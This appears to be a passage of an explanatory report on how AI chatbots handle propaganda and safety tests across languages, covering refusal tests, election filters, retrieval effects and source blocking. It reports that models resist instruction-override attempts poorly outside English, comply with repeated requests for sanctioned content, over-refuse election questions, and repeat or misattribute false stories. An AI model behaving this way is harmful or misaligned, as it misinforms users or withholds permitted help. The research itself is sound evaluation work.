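NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines, which people often use instead and which draw on the same web. NPR and NewsGuard wrote thirty questions about fifteen false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. In July they put the questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

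The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search engines did. NPR judged the search engines leniently, failing a results page only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. A user might still have opened only a bad link on a page that passed. On the other hand, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made the group look worse than Google or Bing would have alone.

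The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, while Bing's usually failed to. Chatbots and search engines linked to state-aligned sites at similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used the pages. When asked about the Taiwanese petition, for example, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

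Some answers that NPR counted as failures contained a warning. For example, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. The chatbot mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

NPR asked all its questions in English, so the results don't show that a chatbot is the better choice for someone who asks in Mandarin or Russian. Chatbots might do worse in those languages if reliable sources are scarce. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few. But chatbots might also do better, because they can draw on pages in other languages. Mike Caulfield, who studies online search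 at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish page had debunked. The chatbot found the page and explained it to him in English, which an ordinary English search would probably not have done.

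## Do safety tests done in English hold in other languages?

NPR asked all its questions in English, and most safety tests are also in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. How well these tests apply to users elsewhere depends on transfer, the degree to which a result in English predicts the result in another locale. Transfer varies with what the test checks. A model's refusal to help with a crime should carry over better than its account of a registration deadline, because the model can refuse without retrieving any web pages.

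### What a safety test can check

Most multilingual safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Models learn to refuse during training, and companies often add filters, separate programs that block some questions or answers. Neither depends on what the web contains in the user's language. If a model refuses in English but not in Nepali, the likely cause is its training or the filter, although retrieved pages can also affect whether it refuses.

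Other tests check whether a model rejects a false premise in a question, such as that an election was stolen. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing multilingual benchmarks measure safety by whether a model refuses, so they miss models that go along with a user's dangerous assumption. A model can use its stored knowledge to reject a famous falsehood, and a search will usually find articles debunking it. But the model has no stored knowledge of a rumour that began last week, and in a data void a search may find only the rumour itself.

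Getting correct information about voting or medicine depends on both the model and the pages available to it. Even a cautious model can't give the woman in Houston the right deadline if it finds only an outdated page. A page with the right information is also of little use if the model leaves out half of it.

Whether a model can direct users to help where they live depends even more on the pages it can retrieve, and on whether the product knows their location. A model that gave everyone the American crisis number, 988, would pass a test run in English from Texas but fail one run in Spanish from Bogotá.

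### Misleading questions about elections

De la Fuente and colleagues ran two of these kinds of test on the same six models. They asked practical questions about voting, and they also wrote five misleading questions for each of the ten states, such as why Michigan opposes cleaning its voter rolls. The models rejected the misleading claims almost as often in Spanish as in English, but their answers to the practical questions were much less complete in Spanish.

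| What the answer did | English (%) | Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted the misleading claim | 91 | 89 |
| Directed a user with a misleading question to official sources | 81 | 69 |
| Answered a practical question accurately and completely | 71 | 55 |

The 2-point gap in refutations may not be real, because with 300 answers to misleading questions in each language, the margin of error is about 5 points. Elsewhere, the study gives the gaps as 1 point for refutation and 14 points for completeness, so completeness still differs much more. A developer who tested only refutations could reasonably conclude that the English results hold in Spanish, and would miss the larger gap in completeness.

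A model that did as well in another language as in English on one test didn't necessarily do so on the other. Muse Spark refuted more claims in Spanish (82%) than in English (76%), but it had one of the largest drops in complete answers to practical questions.

The researchers think the models refute election claims well because journalists and fact-checkers have covered those claims thoroughly. News media supplied 40% of the citations in these answers. The models did better on specific claims about past fraud than on vaguer concerns, which are harder to debunk. Five of the six models failed in both languages to refute the claim in a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

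The scoring may explain some of the contrast. An answer counted as a refutation if it rejected the claim, but a practical answer counted as complete only if it included the relevant deadlines and exceptions. The 12-point gap in directing users to official sources suggests that Spanish answers to the misleading questions were also less useful, even when they got the main point right.

A language model scored the responses to the misleading questions. Analysts checked 5% of its decisions and estimated that it was right 92% to 100% of the time. Errors at that rate could easily hide or create a 2-point gap but are unlikely to hide one as large as 16 points.

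### Government tests in ten languages

AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries and the EU jointly tested language models' refusals and related safeguards in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore led the exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

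The full set had 699 prompts per language, though some languages were tested with only part of it. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. The teams gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, without web search. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

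On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in the other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English.

Privacy was an exception. English answers did worse than those in other languages, often because they began with a warning and then gave the information anyway. The best of the other nine languages scored about 8 points higher than English for one model and 14 for the other. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since chance alone will usually put at least one of nine languages ahead.

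The teams also had a language model judge the answers. Its verdicts differed from the human ones in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The disagreement reached 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The model's most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. These errors are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so an automated test could rank the languages wrongly.

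The exercise is also dated. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three joint exercises published by the international network behind it, in November 2024, February 2025 (the multilingual one) and July 2025, and none after that.

In a much smaller check, Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful prompts to a small Llama model in English and in machine translations into five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but bad translations or mistakes by the program that judged the answers could explain some of it.

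A model can also appear safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. Gaikwad left out a set of copyright prompts because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. In the joint exercise, a Telugu question about a private person's family produced an incomprehensible answer that was partly about Reese Witherspoon's life. The answer revealed nothing private, but it isn't evidence that the model protects privacy. The teams added a "not applicable" label for cases like this.

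### When a chatbot won't discuss elections

Filters that work in one language can fail in another, even when the underlying model is the same. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots blocked questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Their work extends a 2024 report by Romano and colleagues at AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms.

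In one study, researchers used a script to ask Microsoft's Copilot 100 questions in ten languages, twice each. When its filter blocked a question, Copilot replied with a standard message that it couldn't respond to the topic. The filter blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. For the American election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern, because the filter blocked fewer questions in German than in Polish, which has fewer speakers.

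The filter also seemed to react to particular words. In a separate test in five languages, the researchers changed only the election-related terms in otherwise identical prompts. Copilot blocked 91% of the prompts with American terms and 71.8% of those with European terms. In Dutch, it blocked 74% of the American versions and 39% of the European ones.

Three months after the first tests, the researchers repeated 50 of the questions in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. Copilot now blocked about 30% of them in each language. The rates had become more consistent mainly because the English rate had fallen from 90% to 30%. A small gap between languages therefore doesn't show that a safeguard works well in any of them.

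Whether more blocking is better depends on what the chatbot would otherwise have said. In a smaller manual test, Gemini blocked all but 2% of the election questions, while ChatGPT blocked very few and wrongly stated that no EU country has compulsory voting in European elections. Stanusch and colleagues prefer strict blocking to such errors. But a filter that blocks every election question also keeps the chatbot from telling people when to vote, so a refusal that passes a test of caution can still fail a test of how well the chatbot informs voters.

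Tests of a model alone can miss the effects of filters and instructions that a product adds. Anthropic reports that safety instructions on its claude.ai website further improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with the developer interface without them.

Counting refusals also misses answers that leave something out without saying so. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, analysed 156,486 descriptions of political figures, written in the six official languages of the United Nations by 14 models, most of them now superseded. Only 3.3% were refusals. To find omissions, they looked for achievements or accusations that most of the models mentioned but a particular answer did not. This method can't detect something that most models omit.

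Few of the models that refused often also omitted a lot, so a low refusal rate does not prove that a model is open. Noels and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese, but not in traditional Chinese. A test in "Chinese" could therefore give different results depending on the script.

### Does retrieval change a model's safety?

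Giving a model reliable text from the web can make its answers less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, all now old, with and without paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the Wikipedia text, even though about 95% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained safe in almost every case.

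Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes by choosing which documents the models received. They compared answers given without documents to answers based on pages that contained the harmful information, harmless pages on the same subject, or unrelated pages. The five small, open models they tested all gave unsafe answers most often when the pages contained the harmful information. With harmless pages on the subject, most of the models stayed close to their rate without documents, but one became clearly less safe. The effect that An and colleagues found therefore occurs in some models, but retrieval doesn't always cause it.

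*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reviews further evidence that retrieval can lower refusal rates when nobody has tampered with the pages. Retrieval can also make models too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved documents can lead a model to refuse harmless questions, including medical ones.

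Once a model can search, its refusals therefore depend partly on the pages it can find. If pages in Nepali differ from those in English, the same model could behave differently in the two languages even if its training had transferred perfectly. Neither An and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this, because both studies used English questions and English Wikipedia.

Having few web pages in a language could also make a model look safer than it is. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that declines because a request is harmful from one that declines because the pages it retrieved don't contain the answer. The second kind of refusal became more common when the pages were less relevant. A model might therefore score well on safety in Nepali because it finds few relevant pages, and its score could fall as more appear.

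### What a translated test misses

Researchers usually build multilingual tests by translating English ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) is a recent example. Translation keeps the questions the same across languages, which makes the results comparable, but it also keeps the laws, rumours and institutions that the English questions were based on.

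In the Cantonese part of Vij and colleagues' exercise, Canada's AI safety institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese and judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright in Canada expired on 1 January 2016, fifty years after the end of the year Eliot died. A model that helped with the request would have done nothing wrong, but would fail under an answer key based on the original prompt.

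Another gap is rumours that spread in only one language. De la Fuente and colleagues' misleading Spanish questions closely follow the English ones, so they test claims that English speakers already know. They can't show how a model would handle a rumour that circulates only among Spanish speakers and that no fact-checker has covered. The researchers call their results a best case and warn against applying them to new or very local claims.

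An answer key can also favour the wrong sources. If it accepts only guidance from American agencies, it will mark down a model that correctly sends a reader in Bogotá to Colombia's health ministry.

Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who use the system, and compares it to a problem the security researcher Ross Anderson found in cash machine security in 1993. Cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics, but almost all the fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedures. More thorough checks of the mathematics would not have found these faults. In the same way, an automated test can run through thousands of variations on an English list of harms without revealing that the list is incomplete.

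Surveys suggest that such gaps are common. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the gap between safety research on English and on other languages was growing, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found that claims to cover a dozen or more languages are often not true of even one. For both groups of African languages they studied, the datasets had no material on self-harm written in the language by native speakers.

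Some teams now build safety tests from local knowledge. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) introduces a test built for Taiwanese Mandarin, and Gaikwad describes one based on questions from 155 African specialists. Local questions are better for finding harms that nobody thought to include in the English tests, but they may also be harder, so translated questions are better for measuring how well safety carries over from English.

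*Alignment Backfire* (2026), which simulated groups of AI agents in sixteen languages, argues that developers should test safety in every language in which they deploy a model. Developers also need to report the results separately for each language, because an overall score can hide a decline in one of them. Suppose 95% of a test's questions are in English and 5% are in Nepali. If the share of safe answers rises from 98% to 99% in English but falls from 70% to 60% in Nepali, the overall score still rises, from 96.6% to 97.05%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, but a Nepali speaker can't infer from an overall improvement like this alone that the newer model is safer in Nepali.

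### Separating the question from the evidence

Researchers can use a crossed design to measure how much of a gap between test results in two languages comes from the retrieved pages and how much comes from the language of the question. They collect one set of pages by searching in English and another by searching in the second language. They then turn search off and give the model each set with the question in each language.

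Let *A*(*q*, *e*) be the model's accuracy when the question is in language *q* and the pages come from evidence pool *e*. If *en* stands for English and *x* for the other language, the gap between them is

*A*(*en*, *en*) − *A*(*x*, *x*) = [*A*(*en*, *en*) − *A*(*en*, *x*)] + [*A*(*en*, *x*) − *A*(*x*, *x*)].

Only the pages differ in the first bracket, so it measures the evidence part of the gap. Only the language of the question differs in the second, so it measures the query part. The accuracies below for English and Nepali are invented.

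| Language of the question | English pages (%) | Nepali pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 80 |
| Nepali | 76 | 72 |

The total gap is 90 − 72 = 18 points. Changing the pages first lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, and then changing the question lowers it to 72%. The evidence part is therefore 10 points and the query part 8, which makes the Nepali web look like the bigger problem.

With the same figures, changing the question first makes the model's handling of Nepali questions look like the bigger problem. Accuracy falls by 14 points, from 90% to 76%, and then by only 4 when the pages change.

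The split depends on which language is changed first, because the first change also creates a mismatch between the question's language and the pages' language. Here, the two matched accuracies add up to 6 points more than the two mismatched ones (90 + 72 − 80 − 76). A mismatch effect is plausible, since Ki and colleagues found that models often cite most accurately when the correct page is in the question's language. Averaging the two orders gives 7 points for evidence and 11 for the query, but publishing all four accuracies is more informative.

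Nepali pages differ from English ones in both language and content. To separate these effects, researchers could also test the model with English pages translated into Nepali. Suppose it answers 84% of Nepali questions correctly with the translated pages and 72% with the original Nepali ones. The questions and pages are in Nepali in both cases, so the 12-point difference comes from the pages' content. If the translation is good, the other 6 points of the 18-point gap between English and Nepali come from the model's weaker performance in Nepali.

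The questions should all concern one place, such as Texas, so that the correct answers are the same in both languages. The test also needs about 770 questions in each cell of the table to measure a difference between two cells to within 4 points, assuming accuracies of around 80% and independent answers.

Researchers can use the same design to test refusals and responses to false premises by measuring the share of acceptable answers instead of accuracy and adding a condition with no pages. They would still need to test the finished product with live search, because it may respond to a Nepali question by searching in English. Its users would then get the combination that scored 76% here, rather than the one that scored 72%.

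## What reduces the differences between languages?

Better pages in a language would reduce the part of the gap that comes from the web, and better training would reduce the part that comes from the model. Better search could also make up for weak local pages by finding English pages with the missing information. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only in the laboratory, on fixed collections of documents.

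### Publishing better pages

With one official Texas page in Nepali giving the registration deadline, the form and a phone number, a search could return that page instead of pages about elections in Nepal. If the page also denied the rumour that naturalised citizens must register again, the blog repeating the rumour would no longer be the only match for a search about it.

The page needs to be text instead of a scanned notice, and crawlers have to be able to reach it. A company can use several crawlers, so allowing one of them may not be enough. At Mistral AI, the French developer of the assistant Vibe (formerly Le Chat), MistralAI-Index builds the search index and MistralAI-User opens pages when someone asks Vibe a question. An office that blocks MistralAI-Index could be missing from the index even if it allows MistralAI-User.

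The main drawback of translating pages is the work of keeping them up to date. An outdated translation can be worse than none, because a model that favours pages in the question's language may use it instead of the correct English page. An office with little money would probably do better to translate a few essential pages and update them on the same day as the English ones.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this remedy improves answers. An office could find out by translating half of its procedures, chosen at random, and asking assistants about all of them before and after the translation. The gains may be modest where official pages already exist. In the 2026 test of American voting rules, models cited a similar mix of sources in both languages but still left more out of their Spanish answers.

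### Searching in more than one language

A search system can find documents in other languages by translating either the question or the documents. Translating the question takes less computation, but a short query gives the translation software little context, and one wrong term can ruin the search. Documents provide more context, and *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) cites four studies, published between 1999 and 2025, in which translating them worked better. But making a million pages searchable in ten more languages takes ten million translations, and each has to be redone when the original page changes.

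A less demanding method is to translate only the pages that the search has found. The same paper proposes QTT-RAG, in which a language model rates each translation for accuracy of meaning, grammar and naturalness. The answering model receives these ratings with the text and can give less weight to a doubtful translation. In laboratory tests, QTT-RAG's answers reproduced more of the correct answer's wording than those of two earlier methods, CrossRAG and DKM-RAG. But the ratings depend on how well the rating model handles the language, so a model weak in Nepali could give a high rating to a fluent translation with the wrong deadline.

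Translating pages after the search also can't recover pages the search missed, which limits its benefit. Lu and colleagues found that agents lost more accuracy from failing to find foreign-language evidence than from failing to use it.

Another option is to search in several languages at once and merge the results, but the merged ranking can leave out the most relevant page. Suppose a Nepali speaker asks about a new clinic in Pokhara. Five English pages about health care in Nepal get similarity scores between 0.77 and 0.81, while the one Nepali newspaper report that names the clinic gets 0.74 because the search software was trained on less Nepali text. If the model receives only the top five results, it doesn't receive the report.

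A common way round this is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses each page's position in its own language's list. If page *d* is at position *r*ₗ(*d*) in the list for language *l*, its combined score is

*S*(*d*) = Σₗ 1 / (60 + *r*ₗ(*d*)),

where the sum covers the lists that include the page and 60 is a customary constant. The first English page and the first Nepali page both score 1/61, so the model receives the newspaper report. The method would give the same high place to the blog with the voting rumour, however, if that were the first Nepali result. Giving each language an equal place helps only if the language has a page worth reading.

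*Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares retrieval in English, in the question's language and in a mixture of the two. The model gets ten documents each time, so any benefit from mixing languages can't come from having more documents. The questions are multiple-choice, though, and the correct option presumably doesn't depend on where the user lives. The test therefore can't detect any harm from an English page displacing local guidance on which drugs a country's clinics stock.

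Searching all the relevant languages made Command-R's answers about disputed territories more consistent. But foreign reports can displace better local ones, as happened when GPT-5 got the number of evacuees from Ksar el-Kebir wrong.

One compromise is to reserve some search results for local pages when a question concerns a particular town or country, and to rank English pages alongside the others without restriction for questions such as the symptoms of depression. Live products already search across languages, but the controlled comparisons of these methods come from laboratories.

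### Blocking unreliable sources

Developers can filter sources when they train a model, when it searches, or both. *TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering the training data. The developers examined the 300 most common web domains in each language and removed low-quality ones, including sites full of poor machine translation. They also used blacklists of sites linked to propaganda, many of which authorities such as Latvia's media regulator have banned.

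The remaining Russian text contained propaganda, so the developers used software to sort it into 200 groups based on which words tended to occur together. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This removes propaganda copied onto other sites, which blocking a list of web addresses would miss. It may also remove independent Russian journalism about the war and ordinary pages by and for gay people. The benchmarks used to compare TildeOpen with other models test grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, so they don't measure whether the filter reduced propaganda in TildeOpen's answers.

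Filtering search results is easier to test. GDI, which proposes such filters as a partial solution to Russian influence, tested Claude with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, so the test can't rule out a large effect in either direction. It does show that removing the sites doesn't necessarily remove their claims, perhaps because other pages repeat them.

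According to Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test*, Mistral says that Vibe Work, its working environment for customers, has filtering layers that block questionable sources. The company was responding to a study by the Institute of the Estonian Language, which put 75 questions in English, Russian and Estonian to 60 models. All four Mistral models scored below 40% at recognising Kremlin propaganda. Mistral objected that the institute had tested its raw models, and The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* confirms that none of the models could search the web, so the study can't show whether the filter works.

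*New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that at least twelve of Mistral's answers referred to sanctioned outlets such as RT. The models couldn't search, so those references must have come from training, and a search filter can't remove them.

In April 2026, NewsGuard's *Mistral Le Chat AI chatbot repeats falsehoods half the time* reported that Mistral's live assistant, Le Chat, had also cited a Pravda network site for a false story about typhus on a French aircraft carrier. The audit tested Le Chat, and Vibe Work may use different filters.

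Deployed chatbots can block outlets by name, but this doesn't stop reposted copies. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from outlets under EU sanctions. According to The Insider, Meta AI refused, Vibe and Gemini resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some chatbots gave full summaries even after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions.

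### Who decides which sources to block?

Governments, AI companies and private rating firms all draw up lists of unreliable sites. Unlike the companies and firms, a regulator can have legal authority and an appeals procedure. But a developer that accepted every national regulator's list would have to accept Russia's, and could remove independent journalism from its answers in Russian.

Private raters need staff who can read the sites. The lists behind Yang's figures cover English-language media best, and there is little reason to expect better coverage of Nepali or Twi. An assistant that uses only sites rated reliable could therefore lose most of a small language's press, while one that blocks only sites rated unreliable will let through most of that language's spam.

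A short list of trusted sources has the same weakness. Le Chat's news search draws on two news agencies, AFP and AP, according to Mistral AI's *Searching the web*. Both are careful, but neither produces its main news service in Nepali or Twi, and they are unlikely to cover a village council in Nepal or Ghana.

Blocking works worst where a government directs most of the outlets in a language. Removing them all would remove routine reports of floods, exam dates and vaccination clinics, and might leave only anonymous blogs. It makes more sense to judge each source by the question being asked. A state newspaper may be a good source for the opening hours of polling stations but a bad one for whether the election was fair. For the second question, an assistant could look for reporting by exiled journalists and foreign reporting in other languages, and label any state source it still uses. If it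 finds no independent source, it should tell the user.

### Training models to read more evenly

Training can target language preference directly. Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapt a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. In the standard version, a model produces a group of answers to a question, and each answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, for example for being correct. If the group's average reward is *r̄* and its standard deviation is *s*, the advantage of that answer is

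*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *s*.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the last is wrong because the model ignored a useful page in another language. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the wrong answer has an advantage of about −1.7 and each correct answer has one of about +0.6. After training on many such questions, the model should ignore foreign-language pages less often.

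Qi and colleagues change the training procedure and the rewards to account for several languages together. They report competitive results, including with limited training data and with documents in many languages. These are laboratory results, and the method requires access to the model's parameters, so an election office or outside developer couldn't apply it to ChatGPT.

Developers without that access could translate every retrieved page into one language before passing it to the model. The model could then no longer favour a page for its language, but every translated page would be subject to translation errors, and the translated text might no longer show the model which pages were local. Keeping each page's country and publisher beside the translation would preserve that information.

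Changing how a model divides up text can also improve its reading. TildeOpen's developers adjusted its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, until the same content took a similar number of tokens in each of 17 European languages. A fixed limit on retrieved text therefore covers about as much of a page in Latvian as in German. Human reviewers also found far fewer language errors in TildeOpen's writing than in that of leading alternatives, up to ten times fewer in some languages. But the developers report that it only matched similar models on tasks that depend on stored knowledge, so more fluent answers in Latvian are not necessarily more accurate.

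### Counting copies once

An assistant should group copies of the same report before comparing what its sources claim, because nine copies of one mistaken report are only one piece of evidence. TildeOpen's developers used a program called Onion to remove repeated text from their training data. Onion splits each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences and treats the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of them have appeared before. It marks a whole document as a duplicate if more than half of it consists of duplicate paragraphs.

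A search assistant could use the same technique but keep the copies and count each group of them as one source. In the earlier example of conflicting registration deadlines, this would turn a three-to-one majority for the wrong date into a tie, and the assistant would then have to decide which source has more authority.

Comparing word sequences doesn't catch translated copies, because a Spanish translation shares almost no sequences with its English original. Embeddings can match translations, but they may also treat two independent reports of the same flood as copies. If an assistant deletes copies and always keeps the English version, a Spanish speaker loses a link she could have read. Developers have long removed duplicates from training data, but no one has tested whether counting copies once makes a live assistant's answers more accurate in smaller languages.

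### Telling users when evidence is thin

An assistant that can't find good evidence can still warn the user that a claim is poorly supported. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. One of Mistral's answers was a plain yes. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim, explained that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and listed the independent monitors it had checked without finding confirmation.

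Across the whole test, the two models repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites about equally often, but Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. Claude still presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers. Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question varied over eight attempts, from finding no evidence to stating the claim as fact. These results come from two commercial models as they stood in 2026, so they show that better disclosure is possible but not what produces it.

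Assistants should give a similar warning when sources in different languages disagree. If the English page on Texas registration lists a deadline of fifteen days and the Spanish page lists thirty, the assistant could give both deadlines, say which page is newer and suggest calling the registrar. This is less convenient for the user, and people may stop reading warnings that appear on every answer. Assistants should save them for cases where the sources conflict on something the user needs, or where all the reports have the same origin, and put them near the top of the answer.

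### Does EU law require checks by language?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks, including risks to elections, at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. *Article 34*, as reproduced by Prighter, requires the assessment to take into account "specific regional or linguistic aspects", but it does not require companies to test every language or publish separate results for each.

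The law firm Arthur Cox's *Digital Services Act political disinformation a Commission priority* advises companies to consider whether their protections need to be more effective in certain languages, given the war's effects in Central and Eastern Europe. People who use other languages may benefit less from such improvements. A College of Europe brief points out that the DSA's transparency rules on language are based mainly on the official languages of member states, which leaves a gap for widely used languages without that status.

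Bing, which includes Copilot, was already subject to the strictest rules when Stanusch and colleagues tested its election filter. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The risk-assessment duty therefore doesn't bind ChatGPT yet.

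In December 2024, after Romania's presidential election, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok. One question was whether TikTok had dealt properly with the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2025). Opening proceedings doesn't establish a breach, and the case concerns recommended videos and political advertising, not AI answers.

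Other enforcement has focused on different harms. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) highlights children's safety and addictive design. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The finding does not concern language, but it shows that the Commission is willing to challenge the quality of a risk assessment, which can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In principle, it could do the same to a company that had tested its assistant only in English.

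Regulators would need comparable results to reduce the differences between languages. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the European Board for Digital Services' first report on systemic risks for not examining how common each risk is across services or member states. Without such comparisons, weaker protection in Greek or Estonian is hard to detect.

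The EU's AI Act offers less. Citing a 2023 analysis, Stanusch and colleagues write that the Act covers AI systems but does not address content moderation or information-related harms. The EU adopted the Act after that analysis, with added provisions for general-purpose models. Stanusch and colleagues consider it unclear how the two laws will apply to chatbots in practice.

Both laws concern risks in the EU. A company that tests Spanish answers about elections in Spain may improve its model's Spanish in general, but the test wouldn't reveal that an answer about Texas leaves out a deadline.
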